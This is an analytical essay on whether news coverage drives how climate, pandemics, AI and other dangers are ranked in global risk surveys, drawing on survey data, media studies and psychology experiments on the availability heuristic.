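| Biorisks and new pandemics | Largest fall of any risk | Importance |
| Large-scale war | Up 16 places | Imminence |
| Biodiversity decline | Down 17 places | Probably imminence |
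| Large-scale pollution | Down 10 places | Probably imminence |
| Natural resource shortages | Down 8 places | Probably imminence |

Xinhua doesn't say which measure the falls in rank are based on, but it is unlikely to be importance. In Xinhua's list, biodiversity decline fell 17 places and biorisks only eight, whereas according to the UN's own summary, biorisks lost more importance than any other risk. The two accounts are easily consistent if Xinhua's list ranks risks by imminence.

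If so, respondents mostly changed their view of when environmental dangers would arrive, much as GRPS respondents lowered these dangers in the two-year ranking but kept them at the top of the ten-year ranking. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places, which is hard to explain by events because there is no sign that species loss will come later than expected. But it could also have fallen simply because respondents came to expect war, a financial crisis and a breakdown of supply chains sooner.

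The UN report warns that environmental risks which slipped down the list have become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and that issues which draw less attention often lose funding, according to allAfrica. This interpretation of the results gives attention a role, but the survey did not measure how much respondents had read about any risk. MeCCO's count can't show how much coverage biodiversity received either, because it includes an article about disappearing insects only if the article also mentions climate change.

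AXA's results also fit poorly with the news explanation. In 2026 the insurer's experts ranked artificial intelligence above climate change, while the public kept climate first. If reduced coverage were lowering climate's rank, the public should have changed its ranking at least as readily as the experts, who have their own data on storms and floods. But the experts may have changed theirs for reasons specific to their work, since insurers have been adopting AI.

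### Earthquakes, floods and artificial intelligence

If coverage drives ratings, it should do so for risks other than climate. Disasters are a good test because researchers have measured which kinds attract foreign coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, combined a database of 3,769 disasters with 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. For each disaster, they estimated how much more often outlets in other countries mentioned the affected country in the three days after the disaster began.

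Mentions rose by 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after a technological disaster such as a transport accident, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. Fetzer and Garg found no robust increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The pattern was much the same when they widened the window to a week before and after each disaster, which allows for floods that had been forecast.

Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people. This may partly explain why heat gets so little foreign coverage, since its victims usually appear in statistical estimates weeks later. For example, researchers published their estimate of Europe's summer 2025 heat deaths only in mid-September. Social ties between countries also affected coverage. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would raise coverage in Germany about as much as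 one killing 43 in Italy.

On this evidence, earthquakes should come to a newspaper reader's mind more readily than floods or heatwaves. But GRPS respondents ranked non-weather natural disasters, which include earthquakes, 32nd of 33 risks over the next two years and last over the next ten. They ranked extreme weather fourth over two years and first over ten. This comparison is an inference from separate research, since Fetzer and Garg didn't study risk rankings and the Forum didn't measure coverage.

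It also has some weak points. Fetzer and Garg estimated the extra coverage per disaster, but floods are much more common than major earthquakes, so newspapers may well print more about floods over a year. Wildfires and storms, which did attract extra coverage, count as extreme weather on the Forum's list. Respondents also have a good reason to treat the two items differently, since warming makes heatwaves and heavy rain worse but gives no reason to expect more earthquakes in 2036.

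That last point probably explains most of the gap. Respondents seem to have drawn on their knowledge of long-term trends as well as the disasters they could picture most easily. Some of that knowledge must have come from years of climate reporting, so the comparison doesn't rule out some influence from the news. But it's hard to believe, given these results, that people simply give the highest scores to whichever disasters made the biggest headlines.

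Earthquakes provide a second check, this time on the change between 2025 and 2026. The Forum counts non-weather disasters among its environmental risks, so their two-year severity score fell along with the rest. Fewer stories about climate change can't easily explain why people became less worried about earthquakes. News about earthquakes can't explain it either, because one in eastern Afghanistan killed more than 2,000 people on 31 August 2025, while the survey was open. A more likely cause is something that affected environmental risks in general, such as a different mix of respondents or a preoccupation with trade and the economy. The same cause may also account for some of the drop in extreme weather's score. The Forum doesn't give the size of either fall, so the difference between them can't be calculated.

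The rankings for artificial intelligence are harder to interpret. AI was constantly in the news in 2025, yet "adverse outcomes of AI" ranked only 30th over two years, compared with fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that respondents saw the danger as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation. But when asked to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, which put it eighth. A small group of very worried people could produce both results, because about 50 people can lift a risk into the top ten when each respondent picks only one, but have little effect on an average of about a thousand scores. Salience could also produce both results if it brought AI to mind when people had to pick one risk, but not when they had to score each in turn.

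### Why the yearly record can't show the cause

Twenty years might seem enough to calculate a correlation between coverage and climate's place in the ranking. With 20 independent pairs of values, a correlation above about 0.44 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the years aren't independent. A subject that gets heavy coverage one year usually gets a lot the next, and rankings also change slowly. A common correction replaces the number of years, n, with an effective number:

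n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between one year's coverage and the next year's, and b is the same for the ranking. If both were 0.8, the 20 years would be equivalent to 20 × 0.36/1.64, or about 4.4, independent observations. The correlation between coverage and ranking would then have to exceed roughly 0.9 to be distinguishable from chance.

Respondents did not answer the same question in all 20 years. Only the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports use both the current severity question and the current climate items, which leaves two comparable year-to-year changes. That is too few to separate any effect of news coverage from the effects of wars, recessions, a pandemic and American elections.

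Some events change both the coverage and the danger, so more data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Trade conflict is the clearest case in the 2026 results. The tariffs of 2025 made geoeconomic confrontation a bigger threat, so respondents had good reason to move it up eight places to the top of the two-year list. The tariffs also gave newspapers a major story to cover instead of climate. Extreme weather would have lost ground to geoeconomic confrontation even if editors had kept climate coverage at its 2024 level.

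In January 2025, the same American government also announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and the US Federal Reserve left an international group of central banks that works on climate risk. A banker could have heard about the Fed's decision from colleagues or regulators and concluded that climate had become less urgent for the business, without reading a newspaper. Mooney suggests that the administration's absence from the November 2025 climate conference in Brazil helps explain why leading US newspapers published only 362 climate articles that month, with none of the usual conference spike. He thinks the larger cause is a broad shift away from seeing climate change as urgent. If he is right, newspaper editors and survey respondents may both have come to see climate as less urgent without either group influencing the other.

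In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, published in his newsletter ReportEarth, Mooney names the wars in Ukraine and Gaza among the events that may have drawn coverage away from climate. Those wars may also have made survey respondents more afraid of war, as the UN results suggest. But in the GRPS's two-year ranking, armed conflict fell from third to fifth in the same edition in which extreme weather fell from second to fourth. War therefore can't have displaced extreme weather in that ranking, even if it reduced climate coverage.

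The danger from AI and the news coverage of it have grown for the same reason. AI systems became much more capable between AXA's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and newspapers reported on them at length. An insurance expert who moved AI from fourth place to first could have been reacting to those reports, to insurance claims from hacked clients, or to seeing AI do a colleague's job. Any of the three would push climate into second place, so the published ranking would be the same in each case.

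## The pandemic and the parallel surveys of scientists

COVID-19 is an easier case to follow than AI because it dominated the news for about two years before other stories replaced it. Infectious disease rose in the risk rankings in 2020 and later fell, as we would expect if respondents rank risks by how much they have read about them. But climate should then have fallen well behind disease, and it lost very little ground. The pandemic also killed millions of people, so we can't tell from the rise in the disease ranking alone how much was due to news coverage and how much to the events themselves.

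### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

The Forum had warned of a "lethal flu" as early as 2006 (World Economic Forum, *The Global Risks Report 2021*, 2021). Pandemics were among the five most severe risks in its 2007 and 2008 reports (Knutson, *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, 2020), but then dropped down the list. Børge Brende, then the Forum's president, wrote in *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (World Economic Forum, 2020) that infectious disease had reached the top five only once in the previous decade. That was in 2015, when the Ebola epidemic in West Africa helped put it second by impact. A year later it was no longer among the top risks.

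| Report | Position of infectious disease | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | Top five | Impact over ten years |
| 2015 | 2nd | Impact over ten years |
| 2016 | Not among the top risks | Impact over ten years |
| 2020 | 10th on one list, outside the top ten on the other | Likelihood and impact over ten years |
| 2021 | 1st by impact, 4th by likelihood | Likelihood and impact over ten years |
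| 2025 | 27th | Severity over two years |
| 2026 | 27th | Severity over two years |

Brende argued that people feel most threatened by risks they can readily perceive, through "personal exposure, media coverage, or both". He offered no test of this, but his view that coverage influenced the answers is notable because he headed the organisation behind the survey.

Ebola may be a better test of the news's effect on ratings than COVID-19. Few of the Forum's respondents can have been near the epidemic, so most must have known about it from the news or from colleagues, whereas COVID-19 closed their own offices. The ratings were also for risks over the next ten years. If respondents had learned from the epidemic that outbreaks were more dangerous than they had thought, they should still have believed it a year later. A ten-year risk rating that rises and falls that quickly looks like an effect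 of salience. But respondents may instead have seen health workers bring the epidemic under control and reasonably concluded that the world could contain such outbreaks.

Brende also linked climate's dominance of the rankings from 2016 onward to that year's record heat. The heat could not have affected the 2016 edition, because its respondents answered before the year began, but it may have helped keep climate high in later editions.

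The Forum released its 2020 report on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and the report didn't mention COVID-19. For the next edition, more than 650 people rated each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact over the coming decade. Infectious disease came first by impact and fourth by likelihood.

Respondents had good reason to raise their ratings. By the time the World Economic Forum published the results in January 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than two million people, and the working hours lost in a single quarter of 2020 were equivalent to 495 million jobs. Disease ranked higher for impact than for likelihood, whereas availability should mainly raise ratings of likelihood. The higher impact ranking is consistent with respondents having just learned, from the news or their own lives, how much damage a pandemic can do.

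Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* reported that disease had displaced climate change at the top. This is true of the impact list, where "climate action failure" slipped only from first to second. On the likelihood list, extreme weather came first and climate action failure second, both ahead of disease. The Forum also asked when each risk would become a critical threat to the world. During the pandemic, 58% of about 650 respondents chose the next two years for infectious disease and 53% did for extreme weather, a difference of roughly 35 people.

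The later fall from first place to 27th exaggerates the change in opinion. The 2021 ranking covered impact alone over ten years, while the current one covers two years and uses severity scores that seem to reflect likelihood too. Someone who has always thought a pandemic would be catastrophic, but doesn't expect one by 2028, could have given answers consistent with both rankings without changing their mind.

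The two United Nations surveys allow a fairer comparison because they covered the same 28 risks. In the 2024 survey, biorisks ranked 11th in importance and a new pandemic 12th, with scores of 32.3 and 32.1, compared with 37.2 for climate change inaction. Of the respondents who gave a date, 41% expected a new pandemic to harm a substantial part of humanity between 2025 and 2031. By 2026, biorisks and new pandemics had dropped more in importance than any other risk.

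The United Nations explains this by saying that "attention has shifted" six years after COVID-19. News coverage alone does not easily explain the timing. COVID-19 had stopped dominating the news well before 2024, yet respondents that year still ranked a new pandemic among the dozen most important risks, and the record fall came afterwards. If coverage was responsible, its effect must have taken years to wear off. The same slow decline would occur if memories of the pandemic faded, or if respondents reasonably judged that governments had learned something from it.

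### What scientists thought in the middle of the pandemic

Few GRPS respondents study the natural world professionally, so surveys of scientists offer a useful comparison. Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, surveyed scientists in 2019 and again from 16 June to 28 July 2021, the second time with the International Science Council and other partners. Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) describes the second survey, which went only to invited groups. About a fifth of those invited through Future Earth and the Council replied, compared with 4% of those invited through a research group on the social effects of AI. The organisers received 219 complete responses. Participants had at least a master's degree or its equivalent and rated the same 35 risks as the Forum's respondents, with the same wording.

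Wynes, Garard and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk*, compared the results with the GRPS answers collected in 2020.

| Risk and measure | Scientists, 2021 | Scientists' ranking since 2019 | GRPS, 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action failure, impact | 1st | Up | 2nd |
| Climate action failure, likelihood | 4th | Unchanged | 2nd |
| Infectious disease, impact | 3rd | Up | 1st |
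| Infectious disease, likelihood | 5th | Up | 4th |
| Extreme weather, impact | 5th | Down | Below 2nd |
| Extreme weather, likelihood | 1st | Unchanged | 1st |

Scientists ranked disease higher than before, as the Forum's respondents did. But climate action failure also rose, to first place by impact, in a survey taken more than a year into the pandemic. Concern about disease evidently didn't push climate action failure down the ranking, which is evidence against the simplest version of the finite pool of worry. Extreme weather, another climate-related risk, did fall on the impact list.

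Wynes and colleagues also asked the scientists how their perception of overall risk had changed over the past year, and 84% said it had increased or greatly increased. Of the factors they listed to explain the change, 24% concerned the environment, mostly climate change, and 17% concerned the pandemic. These are shares of factors, not of people, so a scientist who listed floods, fires and a failed summit counts three times toward the environmental share. Even so, the gap is surprising because COVID-19 had dominated scientists' work as well as the news. Of the 100 most-cited papers of 2020 and 2021, 98 were related to the pandemic.

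In another question, the scientists described in their own words any risks that the world could commit itself to within ten years, with irreversible or catastrophic results later. Three researchers sorted the answers independently and then agreed on the categories. Climate action failure came up more than three times as often as biodiversity loss, which was second. Salience should affect answers to an open question more than choices from a fixed list, and disease was about as salient in mid-2021 as any risk can be. However, the wording heavily favoured climate, because a threshold that people cross now and suffer from decades later describes a melting ice sheet much better than a virus.

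The scientists' answers are also weaker evidence against a news effect than they appear, because climate coverage peaked in 2021. Someone who ranked risks purely by news coverage could have put both climate and disease near the top that summer. The Forum's respondents answered in 2020, before that peak, so their ranking is slightly better evidence that climate could keep its place while the news was about something else.

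Environmental specialists were overrepresented among the scientists, which could have raised climate's position regardless of media coverage. Wynes and colleagues checked this with a statistical model that included each person's field and the average income of the country where they were based, and found that field didn't significantly predict how scientists rated environmental risks. They also point out that the Forum's respondents rated these risks highly despite knowing more about economics.

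The check is useful but not conclusive. In a sample of 219, with most of the expertise on one side of the comparison, even a moderate difference between fields might not be statistically significant. Many of the other scientists had also joined, or accepted nomination to, a network concerned with sustainability, so a sociologist in this sample may care more about climate than sociologists usually do. The same problem of who volunteers arises in other research on bias among experts.

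### Why likelihood and impact go together

The scientists tended to rate the same risks as both likely and harmful. Wynes and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Squaring it gives 0.23, so the rankings share just under a quarter of their variation. Wynes and colleagues found similar relationships in earlier editions of both surveys.

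They suggest that respondents may be relying on the availability heuristic and judging deadly or heavily reported risks to be more probable. A scientist who had watched months of footage from crowded hospitals could easily picture a pandemic and might have rated it more likely for that reason. If so, the correlation exists partly because news coverage influenced the ratings.

The other reading they offer needs no news at all. The survey asked how likely each risk was to occur "globally (with impacts across multiple countries)" within ten years. A hazard has to be fairly large to meet that description, so the likelihood being rated already depends on size:

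P(counts as a global risk) = P(event happens) × P(harm crosses borders, if it happens)

Suppose two hazards each have a 50% chance of occurring in the next decade, but one would harm several countries in a fifth of cases and the other in four-fifths. The correct answers to the survey question would then be 10% and 40%. Even a respondent who had never read a newspaper should therefore give the more harmful hazard a higher likelihood rating, although both are equally common.

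A third possibility is that people use the scale differently. If some respondents give mostly 4s and 5s and others mostly 2s and 3s, the pooled likelihood and impact ratings will correlate even if no individual links the two. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings before calculating the correlation would show how much of the 0.48 comes from this.

An experiment could separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the question's wording. The organisers could ask a random half of respondents about an event of fixed size, such as an epidemic that kills a million people within a year, and give the other half the usual question. If the correlation were weaker when the size was fixed, the wording would explain some of it. The organisers could also count news stories about each of the 35 risks in the months before the survey. If availability affects the ratings, heavily covered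 risks should get higher likelihood ratings than equally harmful risks with little coverage, a difference the wording would not predict. But editors may cover some risks more because those risks are more likely, so the analyst would need an outside estimate of each risk's likelihood.

The existing results are consistent with both readings. The scientists rated weapons of mass destruction the least likely risk but ranked them sixth by impact. Respondents could have rated them unlikely because they could recall few cases of their use, which would be an effect of availability, or because they had thought about deterrence and treaties. The correlation was similar before the pandemic, which suggests a stable cause. That cause could be the wording, but it could also be availability, since some risks are always in the news more than others.

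The 0.48 comes from a single survey in which nobody recorded what the scientists had read or watched, so it doesn't measure media influence. The GRPS has the same limitation. The respondents are at least the right people to study, whereas most research on news and worry studies the public.

### Scientists beside the Forum's respondents

The first survey of scientists is useful because it was done in 2019, before COVID-19 could influence the answers. *Too Big to Ignore* (Garschagen, Wood et al., 2020) compared the answers of over 220 scientists with those of more than 1,000 respondents to the GRPS for the 2020 report. Each group rated 30 risks. Both placed environmental risks highest, and their leading concerns included climate change, extreme weather, biodiversity loss and water crises. Societal, geopolitical, technological and economic risks followed in a more mixed order, and the scientists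 ranked societal risks higher than the Forum's respondents did.

The two groups had quite different expertise. Economics was the largest field of expertise in the Forum's sample, at 25%, while only 9% specialised in the environment. Among the scientists, a third worked in the natural sciences, 27% in the social sciences and 16% in the physical sciences.

The two groups differed more on how likely the risks were. Both surveys used the same likelihood scale, and the scientists gave higher ratings overall. Garschagen and colleagues had to use the Forum's figures from a year earlier to look at business people separately. In those figures, business people rated both likelihood and impact lower than the Forum's other respondents did. The gap between the scientists and the business people was larger still. These differences matter because the paper often calls the Forum's whole sample "business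 leaders", although only 38% of it came from business.

The impact ratings were harder to compare because the surveys labelled the upper end of the scale differently. The Forum's survey labelled a 4 "severe" and a 5 "catastrophic", while the scientists' survey labelled a 4 "major" and a 5 "severe". If a Forum respondent and a scientist both considered a water crisis severe, the first would have given it a 4 and the second a 5, making the scientist appear more worried. When Garschagen and colleagues counted the scientists' 5s as 4s, the scientists' average was still slightly higher.

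Future Earth fixed the problem in 2021 by using the Forum's labels, with 1 for minimal and 5 for catastrophic, but the gap remained. The scientists gave higher average ratings for both likelihood and impact to every risk except prolonged economic stagnation and debt crises. They answered months later than the Forum's respondents, so events in between could explain part of the difference, but it is hard to think of one that would have raised the ratings of nearly all 35 risks.

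A gap that wide probably has little to do with climate news. In the 2019 comparison, scientists' and business people's likelihood ratings differed most for societal, economic and geopolitical risks, which most of the scientists didn't specialise in. Scientists may be more pessimistic about global dangers, or more willing to give high scores on a five-point scale. Business people may be used to thinking of risks as things a company can manage. None of these tendencies would change the order in which a person ranks risks, which may be why the groups consistently disagreed about the level of risk but still produced similar rankings.

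Scientists and executives ranked the risks in a similar order, which weakens the idea that news alone creates climate's high ranking. Many of the scientists had read or written the research on ecosystems or rainfall themselves, so if newspapers had led executives to overestimate the danger, the scientists should have ranked it lower. But they too put climate and other environmental risks at the top.

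But scientists also read newspapers, and newspapers get much of their climate reporting from scientists. The executives' ranking could therefore depend on the news and still reflect the science fairly. The agreement is evidence against the idea that coverage misleads people about climate's place among global risks, but not against the idea that it informs them.

The comparison is also better evidence of climate's usual rank than of its changes from year to year. Even if news coverage played no part in putting climate near the top, less coverage could still lower climate's rank by two places in a given year. Garschagen and colleagues compared the groups at roughly one moment, and the 2021 survey took place when climate coverage was at its height. Surveys of scientists alongside the GRPS in 2024 and 2025 would have been more informative, because the GRPS's two-year environmental scores fell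 between those years. If scientists who follow the climate through their own data had lowered their scores by as much, reduced news coverage would be an unlikely cause of the fall.

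## Experiments on availability and judgements of risk

Surveys that compare two groups can show that they rank risks alike, but not how people arrive at their ratings. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how common something is and comparing their answers with a known count. The argument that news coverage drives risk rankings rests on two ideas from this work, the availability heuristic and the claim that heavy coverage makes some dangers come to mind too readily. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is much more limited than is commonly assumed.

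### Famous names and the ease of recall

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. They played listeners recorded lists of 39 names. Two lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in the other two the sexes were swapped. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

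In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, and 105 of them chose the first letter for most of the consonants. All five appear more often as the third letter, but words that begin with K are easier to think of. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with about 2,900 people and found the same error.

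The researchers chose cases where the habit would mislead people, so neither experiment shows how often it does. All five letters they tested came from the only eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. For most consonants, going by what comes to mind gives the right answer. In the lists of names, the researchers always made the more famous sex the less numerous one.

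The result with the names also has two possible explanations. Listeners may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, or they may have recalled more of them and judged by the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tested the two explanations against each other in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 students to describe either six or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness from 1 to 10. Most people can easily think of eight or nine such occasions but struggle to get past ten. Twelve examples are therefore harder to produce than six, even though they are stronger evidence.

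Students who described six assertive occasions rated themselves 6.3 for assertiveness on average, and those who described 12 rated themselves 5.2. For unassertive occasions, the averages were 5.2 after six and 6.2 after 12. The students seem to have reasoned that if examples were hard to find, they couldn't be typical. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance but reached it in a second experiment with 158 students. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third experiment, in which the researchers led participants to blame distracting music for their difficulty. Those participants rated themselves as more assertive after 12 examples than after six, as if they were now judging by the number of examples they had recalled.

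Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, though publication bias might account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else about the task must also have influenced people's answers.

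A stronger challenge came from Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a reanalysis on a blog about the credibility of psychological research. It traced much of the pooled effect to seven data points from fewer than ten people each. Giving larger studies more weight and correcting for publication bias reduced the effect to close to zero. The reanalysis also covered 128 published tests, of which 83% were statistically significant. The spread of the results suggests that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

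Two large replications also failed. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated 12 psychology experiments on a nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness experiment, with 1,323 people, was the only one that didn't replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated it with 661 people and found no effect on assertiveness ratings. In three of their four studies, participants who had to produce more examples found the task harder, but this didn't change their judgements.

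Replication Index suggests that ease of recall could matter more when people have no settled view, as when they judge how expensive a shop is, than when they judge their own character. A trade economist scoring the risk of ecosystem collapse may also lack a settled view, though nobody seems to have tested this idea on global risks.

News could still distort a risk ranking even if the feeling of ease has no effect, because readers may overrate a danger when newspapers have left more examples of it in memory. Schwarz and colleagues cite the psychologist Shelley Taylor's view that this explanation would make the availability heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind. The distortion would still matter a good deal to anyone using the ranking.

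### Estimated deaths from 41 causes

The best-known evidence that news distorts judgements of risk comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked Americans to estimate annual US deaths from each of 41 causes, including diseases, accidents and natural hazards. In the version that later researchers reanalysed, 74 participants received the true figure for one cause as a starting point and estimated the rest.

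Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. This error could occur without any influence from the news, since people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. Participants also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that killed about as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues identified these differences by fitting a line relating estimated to actual deaths and checking which causes lay above or below it.

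Botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, road accidents and cancer were among the causes of death furthest above the line. Asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease were below it. A common disease could be above the line even if people underestimated its death toll, as long as they underestimated other common diseases by more. Lichtenstein and colleagues also told participants about the likely sources of bias and warned against them, but the participants still couldn't correct their answers.

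The researchers then counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper over a year. Pachur (2024) recounts in *The perception of dramatic risks* that 19 of the 41 causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer, while tornadoes were the eighth most reported cause. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often, which is about 12 times as many reports per death.

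Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the same researchers, published a fuller analysis of newspaper coverage in 1979. According to a passage quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together, though diseases killed far more people. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as those about deaths from disease and accidents. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compared deaths from 14 risks with articles in major American newspapers from 1999 to 2020, and found that the newspapers still covered sensational risks far more often than chronic illnesses.

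Dramatic causes of death received too much news coverage, and people apparently overestimated how often they occurred. Lichtenstein and colleagues ran regression analyses that suggested an association between coverage and estimates, and they proposed unrepresentative news coverage as one possible reason for the errors. Later authors often repeated this explanation without that qualification.

An association like this could arise in several other ways. Editors and the public both have some idea of which causes kill the most people, so their rankings would agree somewhat even if nobody read a newspaper. Analysts can adjust for the true number of deaths, but adjusting for drama is harder. A tornado is frightening and easy to picture, which gives editors a reason to report it and makes it memorable even to people who know of tornadoes only from films or family stories. Influence can also run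 the other way, if editors print more about dangers that already worry their readers.

A further weakness in the data was that one of the three measures of media exposure was participants' own rating of how often they had heard about each cause of death in the media. Someone who believes that floods kill many people may assume they have read about a lot of floods. Counting newspaper articles avoids this problem, but doesn't show which articles the participants had read.

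### How accurate memories can give the wrong order

A person can get a ranking wrong without exaggerating or forgetting anything. Suppose that in one year there are 20 events of type A and 100 of type B, and newspapers report 90% of the A events and 10% of the B events. A reader who reads and remembers every report will know of 18 A events and 10 B events, and will conclude that A is more common, though B is five times as common.

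| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 20 | 100 |
| Share reported | 90% | 10% |
| Reports the reader remembers | 18 | 10 |

The order reverses whenever the ratio between the reporting rates is larger than the ratio between the true numbers. Here A is nine times as likely to be reported, and B is only five times as common. The reader could correct the error by dividing each count by its reporting rate, which gives 20 for A (18/0.9) and 100 for B (10/0.1). But newspapers don't print their reporting rates, and a reader who never hears about 90 of the B events has no obvious reason to suspect they exist.

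The same arithmetic applies to changes from year to year. If newspapers halve their coverage of A, they report nine A events instead of 18, against ten of B. The reader now ranks B first, although the number of events of each kind hasn't changed. A cut in climate coverage could likewise lower climate's rank without any change in the danger, if people take reported cases at face value.

Whether media coverage distorts people's judgements of risk is an empirical question. A reader who knows that newspapers cover murders heavily and largely ignore strokes can correct for this, at least roughly. People also learn about risks from the illnesses and accidents of those they know, which no editor has selected.

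### Friends, newspapers or dread

Someone asked whether stroke or homicide kills more people could decide in several ways. They could recall people they know who died of each and choose the cause with more cases, do the same with cases from the news, or choose the cause they dread more. A person who knows two people who died of strokes and nobody who was murdered would answer "stroke" by the first method, but probably "homicide" by either of the others. Researchers can therefore collect all three kinds of information from each participant, work out what each method predicts for many pairs of risks, and see which predictions best match the participant's choices.

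Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) tested four possible mechanisms in a comparison of this kind in Germany. Two matched people's choices best, and about equally well: recall of cases from the person's social circle, and a general sense of how often each cause occurs, with estimates that shrink towards the middle of the range. Neither mechanism requires biased thinking, and the second can produce Lichtenstein and colleagues' first kind of error by itself.

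Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) then compared recall with feelings such as dread as predictors of judgements of risk, using student samples in Switzerland. Recall of cases among family, friends and acquaintances again predicted judgements of frequency best, and cases from the media contributed very little. Feelings mattered more when participants rated how risky something seemed, or how much society should spend to prevent a death from it, than when they estimated how many people it killed.

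In 2024, Pachur re-examined the 1978 study's best-known claim, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested this statistically. Pachur searched 816 articles and found only two other datasets that recorded both frequency judgements and media coverage for a similar list of causes. These came from the German study of 2005 and the Swiss study of 2012, both of which he had worked on.

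He first classified 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, going by how the original researchers had described them. A separate group of 250 people also rated how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings largely agreed with the classification. He then ranked the causes three times in each dataset: by actual deaths, by media coverage and by participants' estimates. To put every list on the same scale, he converted a cause's rank r among N causes, counting from the least frequent, to

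(r − 1)/(N − 1)

which runs from 0 to 1. Distortion is the difference between two of these values. A cause that comes tenth from the bottom of 41 for deaths but 30th for coverage has an actual rank of 9/40 and a media rank of 29/40, so the media overrepresent it by 0.5, or half the length of the list.

Pachur compared dramatic and undramatic causes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if the two groups differ as they are if they don't. A value below 1 favours no difference, so 0.2 means the data are five times as probable if drama has no effect as they are if it has one.

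| Data | Country and respondents | Media overrepresent dramatic causes | People overestimate dramatic causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | United States, 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| 2005 | Germany, 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 2012 | Switzerland, 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The media figures are strong evidence that dramatic deaths get more than their share of coverage. The German result is weak when causes are sorted into two groups, but it rises to 62 when the ratings of drama are used. For people's estimates, only the American data support the well-known conclusion, and the three datasets together favour no difference by about seven to one.

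Across the three datasets, drama raised a cause's place in media coverage by 0.256 of the list relative to undramatic causes, or about ten places out of 41. But it raised the cause's place in people's estimates by 0.032, or little more than one place, with a plausible range from about one place down to four places up.

Pachur also found that, once actual deaths were taken into account, the cases participants recalled from their social circles were clearly associated with their estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 120. For media coverage the factor was 0.17, or about six to one against any association. Relying on friends and family made sense, because the order of causes within people's social circles matched the true order better than media coverage did. Pachur infers that people remember where they came across a case, and may set aside examples from the news when they have better ones.

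This seriously challenges the news explanation, but the evidence is less one-sided than the end of the paper's title, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", suggests. When Pachur added eight datasets that recorded only people's estimates, the combined Bayes factors moved to 0.40 and 0.67, which are inconclusive on the scale he uses. With the ratings of drama, the estimated effect was small, but its plausible range no longer included zero. Medical Xpress' *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* (2024), a university press release, overstates the result by reporting that the extra studies confirmed his conclusion. The studies suggest that drama has a small effect or none on people's estimates, and certainly a much smaller effect than it has on newspaper coverage.

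The finding about social circles is also a correlation, so it needs the same caution as the older finding about newspapers. People who think heart disease is common may search their memories harder for relatives who had it. The analysis also covered only about 40 causes of death in each country, and its three predictors (actual deaths, media coverage and cases in the social circle) overlap. With so few causes, a modest effect of media coverage would be hard to separate from the effects of the other two.

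Pachur limits his claim to estimates of how many people die. He writes that media coverage may still affect what the public considers important, how worried people are, and how risky a technology seems to them. Respondents to a survey of global risks make judgements closer to these than to estimates of deaths.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Tyler and Cook (1984) argued that media reports affect what people think about risks to society more than what they think about risks to themselves, an idea now known as the impersonal impact hypothesis. Someone who reads about a wave of burglaries may decide that crime is a growing national problem but not buy a new lock, because they know of no break-ins on their own street.

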